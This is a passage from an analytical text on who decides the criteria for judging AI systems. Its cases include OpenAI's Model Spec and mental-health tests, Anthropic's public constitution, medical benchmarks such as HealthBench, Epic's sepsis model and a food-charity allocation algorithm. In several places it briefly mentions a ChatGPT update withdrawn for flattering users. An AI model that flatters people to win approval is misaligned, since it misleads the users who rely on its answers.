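The tests rely on expert review and detailed guides to good and bad answers in such conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis, and from 77% to 91% on prompts related to suicide. OpenAI includes deliberately difficult prompts in these tests, so failure rates in ordinary use may be quite different. The model improved a great deal by the written standard, but the tests don't measure whether the people who talk to it are better off.

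heise online's *ChatGPT* adds that these cases will feature in the safety tests of future models. That gives the clinicians' advice a lasting effect on the criteria, which is more than most of the outsiders in Kallina's survey of AI companies achieved. The clinicians still had no decision authority, since OpenAI decides what score is good enough and whether to launch. They can also speak about patients without being patients themselves. OpenAI has since described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which come closer to measuring what happens to someone over time than a click on one answer does.

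### OpenAI's survey of the public

OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes an earlier pilot in which the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans which AI risks worried them most. The resulting list was meant to inform tests and release criteria. OpenAI did not mention the list when it described its four checks in 2025.

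OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the larger exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. They also rated criteria for a good answer and wrote some of their own. In a later post on the same data, OpenAI explains that participants scored how much they cared about each criterion from 0 to 10, but never saw the criteria others had written.

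Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time, and disagreed with it most on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is a little hard to interpret because OpenAI chose the prompts and, as the company acknowledges, the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the Spec itself.

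OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would bring it closer to the participants' views. In one version, an AI model proposed changes and kept those that improved agreement. In another, a researcher read the answers, proposed changes, and noticed a preference about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated version missed. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording reflected what they had meant.

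This was a consultation with a built-in limit. OpenAI says that the higher a rule stands in the Spec's hierarchy, the less likely it is to adopt a proposed change to that rule. The public therefore had the least influence over the highest rules, which users can't switch off.

### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

Two years earlier, in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment, Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The invitation to participants, quoted in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" A constitution here is a list of written principles that a model uses during training to choose between possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

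The researchers chose the 1,002 participants to match the adult population on age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race, and they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that could not be implemented through a constitution, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements.

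To choose among the statements, software first grouped participants who voted alike, which produced two groups. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying together the estimated share of each group that agreed with it. A small group's strong objection can therefore keep a widely supported statement out of the constitution. If 95% of a group of 800 and 30% of a group of 200 supported a statement, it would have 82% support overall but a score of only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. The lowest score accepted into the constitution was 0.723, so a statement supported by 85% of each group would have narrowly missed inclusion (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225).

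The researchers, not the public, set that threshold. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, because they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar size. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list placed more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

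Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (correct answers) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (correct answers) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (rating from head-to-head comparisons) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (rating from head-to-head comparisons) | 0 | 22 |
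| Social bias on nine dimensions | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |

The bias test checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Public input clearly did not make the model less capable, which had been a reasonable worry. The difference in harmlessness was barely significant, and the paper labels it inconsistently. If a higher rating is better, as the text implies, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

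The participants had more influence over the text than those in OpenAI's survey, because their votes decided which statements went in and the researchers changed the wording as little as they could. But the participants could not make decisions about any product, and they supplied only goals, such as impartiality, with no say in how to test for them. The researchers picked the benchmarks, none of which directly measured whether the model followed its constitution, and left the model to deal with conflicts between principles.

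Like Anthropic, OpenAI looked for views that people shared. This leaves the company's staff to decide disputed questions, such as how a chatbot should handle political or sexual content.

### The case for user choice

One answer to such disputes is to let each user decide. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that training models to obey only the instructions the company considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Most of the Spec's rules are therefore defaults that users can change, so someone who asks for a brutal joke at their own expense should generally get one. Users usually know better than OpenAI what they are trying to do, and no single personality will suit 500 million people. Lambert raises the possibility that the withdrawn model was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and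 debate.

This is a good argument for respecting users' instructions, but a weaker one for training on their clicks. Someone who asks for nothing but encouragement has made a choice and can reverse it. Clicking thumbs-up is a reaction to one answer, usually without seeing an alternative, and the user may not know that the click could influence how the model responds to other people. OpenAI similarly lets users change the model's tone just by the way they talk to it, but requires them to ask explicitly if they want it to depart from defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity.

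The October 2026 version goes further. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and equally against one that privately decides what a person really wants. If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can say so, but the user decides. This seems a sensible way to account for later regret without letting the company overrule people, although it will help less when someone is too unwell to reconsider.

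Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases, which matter here because a test for sycophancy must distinguish kindness from flattery. OpenAI has published tests based on the Spec, so these goals now have metrics, which the rule against flattery lacked in April 2025. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the company admits its models don't yet fully follow the document.

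OpenAI's employees still write the Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from various departments, whom OpenAI calls "cross-functional stakeholders", approve the final text. The company has again consulted the public, asking where people disagree with the new version.

The goals now include people who don't use ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that "care" includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. But in the same update, OpenAI began letting users override the rule on controlling side effects. If a user asks ChatGPT to clear a busy week, for example, the user can allow it to cancel meetings that other people depend on, and those people can't object beforehand. Mowshowitz regrets the change but passes on an AI model's assessment that it makes little practical difference, given what users could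 already do.

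## Medical AI judged by developers, doctors, hospitals and patients

In May 2025, two weeks after it began withdrawing the flattering update to ChatGPT, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well language models respond in conversations about health. It relies on physicians' judgement instead of users' clicks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Doctors also wrote the marking rules, which gave them far more influence over the criteria than the public had in OpenAI's surveys. Hospitals that buy medical AI have other concerns, and patients may want something different from both doctors and hospitals.

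### Turning doctors' judgements into a score

A worried parent's question about a fever can have several good answers, so marking a response is harder than marking a multiple-choice exam. HealthBench uses rubrics, in which doctors list things a good answer should or should not contain. An AI model usually checks answers against these lists. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a page of instructions for running the test with software from the British government's evaluators, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the default marker, though whoever runs the test can choose another.

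A good rubric item leaves the marker little room for interpretation. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which describes a different benchmark with AI-written rubrics, requires each item to have a yes-or-no answer and to use the patient's actual results. Its sample item is "The answer correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL". Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. An answer that gives 1.9 mg/dL fails the item, as does one that only says the kidneys look fine.

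How much the item should count is a separate decision. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark based on online medical consultations in China, each criterion is worth between −20 and 20 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. Suppose a patient asks whether she can take a painkiller every day, and the answer's score is the points it earns divided by the 20 positive points available.

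| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that one normal result does not rule out later kidney damage | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises another blood test | 7 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a dangerous dose | −20 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 13 of 20 (65%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |

If the penalty for the dangerous dose were only 5 points, answer B would score 75% and beat answer A, even though neither answer had changed.

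In MedRealMM, physicians control both the criteria and their weights. An AI model drafts a rubric from the consultation and the original doctor's reply. Physicians then point out missing criteria, wrong weights and unsafe advice that the draft overlooked, and the process ends only when they have no more changes to request. They therefore have decision authority over the rubric, which few of the outsiders in the earlier cases had. The patients whose consultations supplied the questions do not review the rubric.

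### Where doctors agree

Doctors can disagree about what a good answer contains, and a rubric written by one doctor may include personal preferences. OpenAI made a version of HealthBench, called Consensus, that at least two physicians had validated. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of research, also describes a Hard version with 1,000 of the more difficult conversations. OpenAI later published results for seven of its models on all three versions. The best scores were 59.8% on the full test, 31.6% on Hard and 92.8% on Consensus, where the weakest model scored 82.6%.

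These models already met most of the criteria that several doctors had confirmed, and they differed much more on the rest. The scores alone can't show why. Doctors may agree mainly on basics, or some of the remaining criteria may reflect one doctor's taste, in which case a model can lose points for an answer that another doctor would have liked.

Other medical benchmarks depend on even fewer people. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) collects 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies and uses them to check AI markers against human ones. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models, but only 11 physicians did the scoring. They gave each of the 5,250 entries fewer than two scores on average, which provides little evidence of how often they would disagree. If developers choose AI markers for their resemblance to these 11 doctors, the doctors' habits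 could affect the scores of many models.

Averaging the scores is also a choice. According to the same survey, leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but their performance fell by a third in the worst cases. They were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. A developer comparing two models may reasonably look at the average, but a patient with chest pain needs the one answer they get to be right.

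### A version for clinicians

In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot that is free for verified American physicians, pharmacists and some other medical staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the company's finding that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on the test, even when they had unlimited time and internet access. *InclusionMed* (2026), which sorts medical benchmarks by the people they serve, describes the test's 525 conversations, in which a clinician asks for professional help. Physicians again wrote a separate rubric for each case. The main change is that the user is now a professional who can spot some of the model's mistakes.

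Nigam Shah, who works on another medical benchmark, MedHELM, said in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that grading against physician-written criteria was "a very good way to do such evaluations". Shah also pointed out that the original HealthBench test concentrates on situations outside health systems. That makes it a poor guide for a hospital manager deciding whether to buy an AI system.

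OpenAI also kept a good deal of control. It picked the doctors, and it could publish the results to promote a product released on the same day. The physicians supplied goals and a metric, but HealthBench has no pass mark below which OpenAI would have to hold a model back.

### The sepsis warning that hospitals tested for themselves

A hospital can check a developer's accuracy figures against results from its own patients, and for one sepsis model the difference was large. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

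Epic measured accuracy the same way as the company behind COMPAS, by the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021 Andrew Wong and co-authors published a test on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 0.63. The alerts missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although they went off for 18% of all patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three outside studies and got 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

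In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest three reasons for the first model's poor results. The model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, but doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. Epic also compared the model's scores with outcome labels that were not clinical, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals. The choice of labels is a question of success criteria, because whoever defines a case of sepsis partly decides how accurate the model will look.

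### What a hospital has to count

A hospital cannot work out how many nurses a ward needs from a model's accuracy of 0.82. If 40 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a model that catches 60% of them finds 24 and misses 16. If 13% of the patients it flags develop sepsis, it also raises 161 false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking those false alarms would take nurses about 27 hours. The hospital pays for those hours, and a nurse who has just checked six healthy patients may be slower to check the seventh. The hospital therefore needs to know the number of missed cases, the number of false alarms per true case and the staff time, which it cannot calculate from accuracy alone.

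Epic released a new version in 2022 that each hospital can adjust using its own past patients' records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare the sites, they used the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
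| Accuracy (guessing = 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients wrongly flagged per true case | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version did better than the old one on every measure at every site, and this time Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86) were close to what outsiders found. It usually gave a warning some hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But a hospital could not safely copy another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer.

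Alerts outnumber flagged patients because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduces their number but doesn't make any single alert more accurate. Accuracy also depends on what evaluators count. At Michigan it is 0.82 if each hospital visit counts once, and 0.75 if each score counts separately and has to predict sepsis within four hours.

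The 60% figure leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues excluded them on Epic's advice, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so with them included, the model would have caught about 42 in every 100. A warning might not have helped these patients much, since they were already very ill when they arrived, but their families would still count them.

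The definition of sepsis leaves a more troubling gap. The study counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered both a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics, so someone with sepsis whom nobody treated for it would not appear among the missed cases. Evaluations of hiring software similarly miss good applicants whom the software rejected.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether the model saves lives, and they call for research on deaths. All four health systems had adjusted the model before switching it on, so the results may not apply to hospitals that use it unadjusted.

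### Which hospitals check

Hospitals with plenty of analysts can repeat this kind of work, but many others rely on the seller. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), written for the American government's health-technology office, gives the newest national figures on local testing, from a 2024 survey. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 74% had tested at least a few for bias. Fewer had tested all or most of their models, with 71% doing so for accuracy (up from 63% in 2023) and 57% for bias (up from 44%).

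The rates varied widely between kinds of hospital:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most models for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Not using the leading records company | 52% | 45% |
| Using the leading records company | 80% | 64% |

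For-profit hospitals had the highest testing rates, at 83% for both accuracy and bias. Healthcare Dive's article on an analysis of the 2023 survey adds that testing was more common in hospitals with high operating margins and in those that developed their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives the researchers' likely explanation that building and testing a model take similar skills. Small independent hospitals therefore seem most likely to accept a developer's criteria, and they have the fewest people to notice if those criteria don't suit their patients.

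Some of the gap reflects respondents' lack of knowledge rather than a lack of testing. In 2024, 15% did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy and 21% did not know whether it had tested for bias, so only a few per cent said outright that it had tested nothing. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, which makes the "don't know" answers a little worrying. About half of the hospitals invited did not reply, and although Chang and colleagues weighted the results to adjust for this, hospitals that test their models may have been more likely to reply.

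Since then, AI has become more common in hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) find in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025. The most common use was software that writes notes from recordings of appointments, which needs different tests from a sepsis score. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI. An outside body may persuade more hospitals to check their models, but a hospital with no analysts will still need help to do it.

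### Microsoft's diagnostic system

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts, who decide what to ask the patient and what to look for in a physical examination. It then orders tests, updates its theories based on the results, and orders more tests if needed.

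According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians with textbooks and online references scored 36%, and physicians without them scored 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A cheaper configuration got 81% of the difficult cases right, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

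These results are impressive, and the difference is too large to come from a few badly chosen cases. But its size depends on the conditions Microsoft set for the doctors. The system was 3.8 times as accurate as doctors without references and 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who had them. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had reported an accuracy more than four times that of experienced physicians in the 2025 version of the test. Microsoft also tested doctors one at a time, while a patient with a hard-to-diagnose illness would normally see several specialists.

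| Scored | Left out |
|---|---|
| Whether the system found the expected diagnosis | Whether the patient then got good treatment |
| Which evidence it asked for | Whether the patient recovered |
| Estimated cost of the tests it ordered | Actual hospital spending |
| Individual physicians' accuracy on the same cases | The accuracy of specialist teams |

A single accuracy figure also counts every wrong diagnosis equally. Mistaking one mild virus for another lowers the score as much as missing a cancer, though patients would hardly consider the two errors equally serious. The estimated cost of tests is useful to whoever pays for them, but it doesn't measure pain, risk or time spent waiting for results.

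Microsoft plans another study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This will test whether the system can accurately assess people who forget their symptoms or describe them badly. The study still uses doctors' opinions as the standard, so researchers would need to measure patients' recovery separately.

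### What patients could ask for

None of these benchmarks or studies gave patients the authority to make decisions. The sepsis study used patients' records without their consent, a requirement the ethics boards waived because the risk was minimal. In the hospital survey, the possible answers to who was accountable for evaluating AI were executives, committees, department heads and IT staff. A committee might include a patient, but the answers would not show this.

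Some rubrics include patients' views as information. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* requires that, when a patient is part of the conversation, the criteria cover what the patient reports about symptoms and taking medicine. The answer earns credit for interpreting those reports clinically. Checking whether the patient understood the advice or could follow it would require another criterion.

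InclusionMed includes CHI-Bench, a benchmark where stakeholders' interests differ more. In a third of its 75 administrative cases, an AI agent reviews for an insurer whether treatment is necessary. The agent succeeds if it completes the task correctly. InclusionMed sensibly assigns the benchmark to healthcare administrators, because they would use the agent. The patient waiting for the insurer's answer is a decision subject and might add another criterion, such as how quickly she could get a refusal reviewed.

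Patients would probably judge a sepsis warning first by whether it improved survival. They might also want to know how often false alarms led to unnecessary antibiotics, and whether staff came when the alarm was real. These are guesses based on patients' interests, and the loan experiments showed that such guesses can mispredict what people choose, so it would be better to ask patients. When patients at English hospitals were asked about emergency waiting times, their accounts contradicted the official figures.

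### Should doctors have the last word?

Doctors have a better claim to set clinical criteria than most experts have to set criteria in other fields. A patient usually can't tell whether a dose is dangerous, and a rubric that is wrong about this could reward a model for harmful advice. Doctors have also seen what happens after a missed infection and after an unnecessary drug. Hospital researchers, many of them in medical departments, showed how badly Epic's first model performed. If patients rated answers by how reassured they felt, they might repeat OpenAI's mistake with thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI later turned to clinicians for advice on mental health.

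But much of this argument concerns medical facts, and criteria also involve value judgments. Doctors' training qualifies them to judge whether a dose is dangerous, but whether a clear explanation should earn 3 points or 10 depends partly on what patients value. So does the number of false alarms to accept in order to catch one more case of sepsis. Doctors and nurses have their own stake in that number because they answer the alarms. If they chose the alert threshold alone, they might set it too high, while patients choosing alone might set it so low that tired staff began to ignore the alerts.

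The consent that gives a doctor authority to treat a patient does not cover these choices either, because hardly any patients know that their hospital has a sepsis threshold.

Involving patients poses practical problems. A person with sepsis is too ill to join a committee, and the people who volunteer for one may be healthier, richer and better educated than most patients. Survivors and bereaved relatives could take part, though, and a hospital could recruit them from its own records instead of waiting for volunteers. They would need to see that at one threshold the model catches 24 of 40 cases with 161 false alarms, and how the next threshold up or down would change those numbers, but they would not need to understand how the model works.

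A reasonable division would let doctors decide what is medically true and which errors are dangerous, and give patients a binding vote on which outcomes the hospital measures. Doctors and patients would need to set the threshold together, with help from someone who knows how many alarms the night shift can handle. The Boston study would be a good place to try part of this. Microsoft did not give a start date when it announced the plan, so the researchers may still have time to ask patients what to record.

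## A food charity that let its stakeholders vote on the algorithm

If a hospital gave patients a vote on its criteria, it would need a method for combining their votes with those of doctors and managers. Researchers built such a method with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to pantries, shelters and other organisations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff designed an algorithm that recommends where each donation should go.

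Employees called dispatchers had been matching donations to recipient organisations by hand, and on a busy day each handled more than 100. They often picked whichever organisation was convenient, so 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to distribute the food more fairly and reduce the dispatchers' workload. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so taking food to people in greater need can mean a longer drive. The staff weren't sure how to balance need against distance, so they were willing to ask other people.

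### Who took part

All three employees who oversaw the matching took part. To recruit the other groups, the charity emailed its contact list, and the researchers answered replies in the order they arrived while checking that the participants had varied experience. They recruited eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one participant. The study lasted a year and paid participants $10 an hour. Of the 23 participants, 15 finished all the individual sessions.

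The people who eat the food had no vote, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. The lack of contact details was a real obstacle. Clients' unfamiliarity with the process is a weaker reason, because someone who has never heard of 412 Food Rescue can still say whether her pantry runs out of food every other week.

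### Turning opinions into models

Participants could not meet to discuss every donation, so the researchers built a model of each person's views that could rank recipients on that person's behalf. They took the factors from an earlier study of what the charity's stakeholders considered fair, by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. (Leah Lizarondo co-founded the charity.) They kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data:

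- travel time from the donor
- the number of clients the organisation serves
- poverty, income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- weeks since the organisation's last donation, and its total over three months
- whether the donated food is a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

Each participant then saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which one should get the donation. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each factor. A recipient's score is the sum of each factor multiplied by its weight. For example, suppose every factor runs from 0 to 1, and someone's choices imply a weight of −2 for travel time and 3 for poverty. A nearby pantry with 0.2 on both factors scores −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2. A more distant one, with 0.5 for travel time and 0.8 for poverty, scores −1.0 + 2.4 = 1.4 and ranks higher. The method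 assumes that people's judgements vary randomly around these scores, so a choice between two recipients with similar scores could go either way.

Fifteen participants also wrote explicit rules, giving points to different levels of each factor. They later saw both of their models without labels and chose the one that better represented their views. Ten chose the model learned by the software, and five chose their own rules. On 50 new pairs, the learned models matched participants' choices 83% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the rules. For one volunteer, however, the learned model matched only 56% of choices, slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing.

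The same person could express different opinions under the two methods. One employee's rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her choices between pairs gave more weight to travel time, because comparing them reminded her of her daily work. She chose the learned model because she found it more realistic. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his rules, although they matched 76% of his choices and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should rest on principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. The learned model's higher accuracy gave him no reason to prefer it, because accuracy was measured against those same answers.

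The eight people who left early never compared two models, but the final algorithm still used the models they had trained, including four of the six donor models.

### Counting the votes

For each donation, every model ranks the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With three recipients, each ranking gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. The recipient with the most points wins. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because it is fairly simple and works well even when estimates of what people want are imprecise.

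The researchers also asked participants how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought the weight should depend on a group's role. On average, participants gave 46% of the weight to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly everyone gave the staff the most weight because staff run the operation and know the whole system. Even the donors gave themselves little weight, since they have no part in the process once the food leaves their premises.

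Members of each group share its votes equally. Out of 100 votes, each employee has about 15, each recipient organisation and each volunteer about three, and each donor just under two. Participants set this weighting themselves, although the researchers decided to average their answers and count each person's equally.

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose a donation could go to a nearby pantry, a school club or a distant pantry in a poor area, and the members of each group agree with one another.

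| Group | Published weight | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Nearby pantry | School club | Distant pantry |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Distant pantry | Nearby pantry | School club |
| Volunteers | 19 | Distant pantry | School club | Nearby pantry |
| Donors | 11 | Distant pantry | Nearby pantry | School club |

Adding the points in the order staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors gives these totals:

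| Recipient | One vote per group | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4 | 92 + 24 + 0 + 11 = 127 |
| School club | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 46 + 0 + 19 + 0 = 65 |
| Distant pantry | 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 = **6** | 0 + 48 + 38 + 22 = 108 |

The distant pantry wins if the groups have equal weight, but the nearby pantry, the staff's first choice, wins with the published weights. It wins even though groups holding 54% of the votes put the distant pantry first, because a Borda count also gives points for second place and two groups put the nearby pantry second. If only first choices counted, the distant pantry would win. The counting rule can therefore matter as much as the weights, and participants had less control over it. They heard how the Borda count worked and generally liked it, but three found it hard to think of an alternative.

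The algorithm recommends organisations, but a dispatcher at the charity decides where each donation goes. The dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, with each one's combined score and its average ranking by each group. Almost all the participants welcomed leaving the decision to the charity. They thought a dispatcher might know things that weren't in the algorithm's data, such as which organisation makes peach pies.

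### The simulated results

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018, comparing its choices with those the dispatchers had made. They also measured how evenly donations were distributed using the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
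|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations much more evenly and sent somewhat more food to poorer areas. The charity had worried that a fairer distribution would mean more driving, but trips were slightly shorter.

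The comparison may overstate the algorithm's performance, though, because the simulation could not show whether a recipient would have turned a donation down or whether a volunteer would have made the trip. It did exclude organisations that were closed or couldn't handle the type of food. Volunteers can be hard to find in some places. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) cites an earlier finding that, with an algorithm for engaging volunteers, almost 90% of food rescues succeeded in areas such as the city centre, but only 40% did in some outer suburbs.

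The results also can't show how much of the improvement came from participation. Dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had recently served and choose them again. Any algorithm that accounted for past donations might have corrected this, even one the staff had designed alone. Choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini index of 32. A comparison with an algorithm using only the three employees' models would have been more informative, but the study doesn't report one.

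Participants decided what makes a good match, but the researchers chose the metrics for this test, based on the charity's aims of sharing food more fairly without making trips longer. Nobody set a threshold, such as a Gini index below 50, that the algorithm had to meet before the charity would use it.

### How participants judged the process

All the participants who gave final interviews said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it. Eight felt more positive about the charity, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were. The answers are encouraging, but they came from people who had chosen to take part and were interviewed by the researchers who built the system. One donor considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, an experience a charity could hardly offer to thousands of people.

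The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips, but the volunteers' models varied, and some gave need as much weight as trip length. One employee suspected that she had mostly been hearing from people who complained. The employees also found that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones, although they had all been making decisions on the charity's behalf.

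One volunteer, who gave heavy weight to poverty, income and access to food, trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave these factors less weight. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had contributed to it. Her reaction seems reasonable, and it supports showing people the separate models, since she could not have learned about the disagreement from a combined ranking.

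### A general method for recommender systems

412 Food Rescue had only a few groups to consult and already knew who they were. A music-streaming service's recommender system, the software that suggests what to play next, affects more groups: listeners, artists, songwriters, record labels and perhaps concert venues. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) set out a method for evaluating such systems from several parties' points of view. They point out that most research on these systems has measured only the experience of the person who receives the recommendations.

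To identify the parties, Burke and colleagues suggest starting with the company that runs the system, which can help the evaluator find its users and the people who supply the items. Interviews with those people should reveal others, such as songwriters who earn royalties. The evaluator asks each group what it values, turns the answers into goals, and chooses metrics for them. Members of the group then check whether the metrics represent their goals and can distinguish good results from bad ones. If the evaluator wants an overall verdict, the last step is to choose how to combine the results. The evaluator can return to an earlier step at any point, for instance if a new party turns up.

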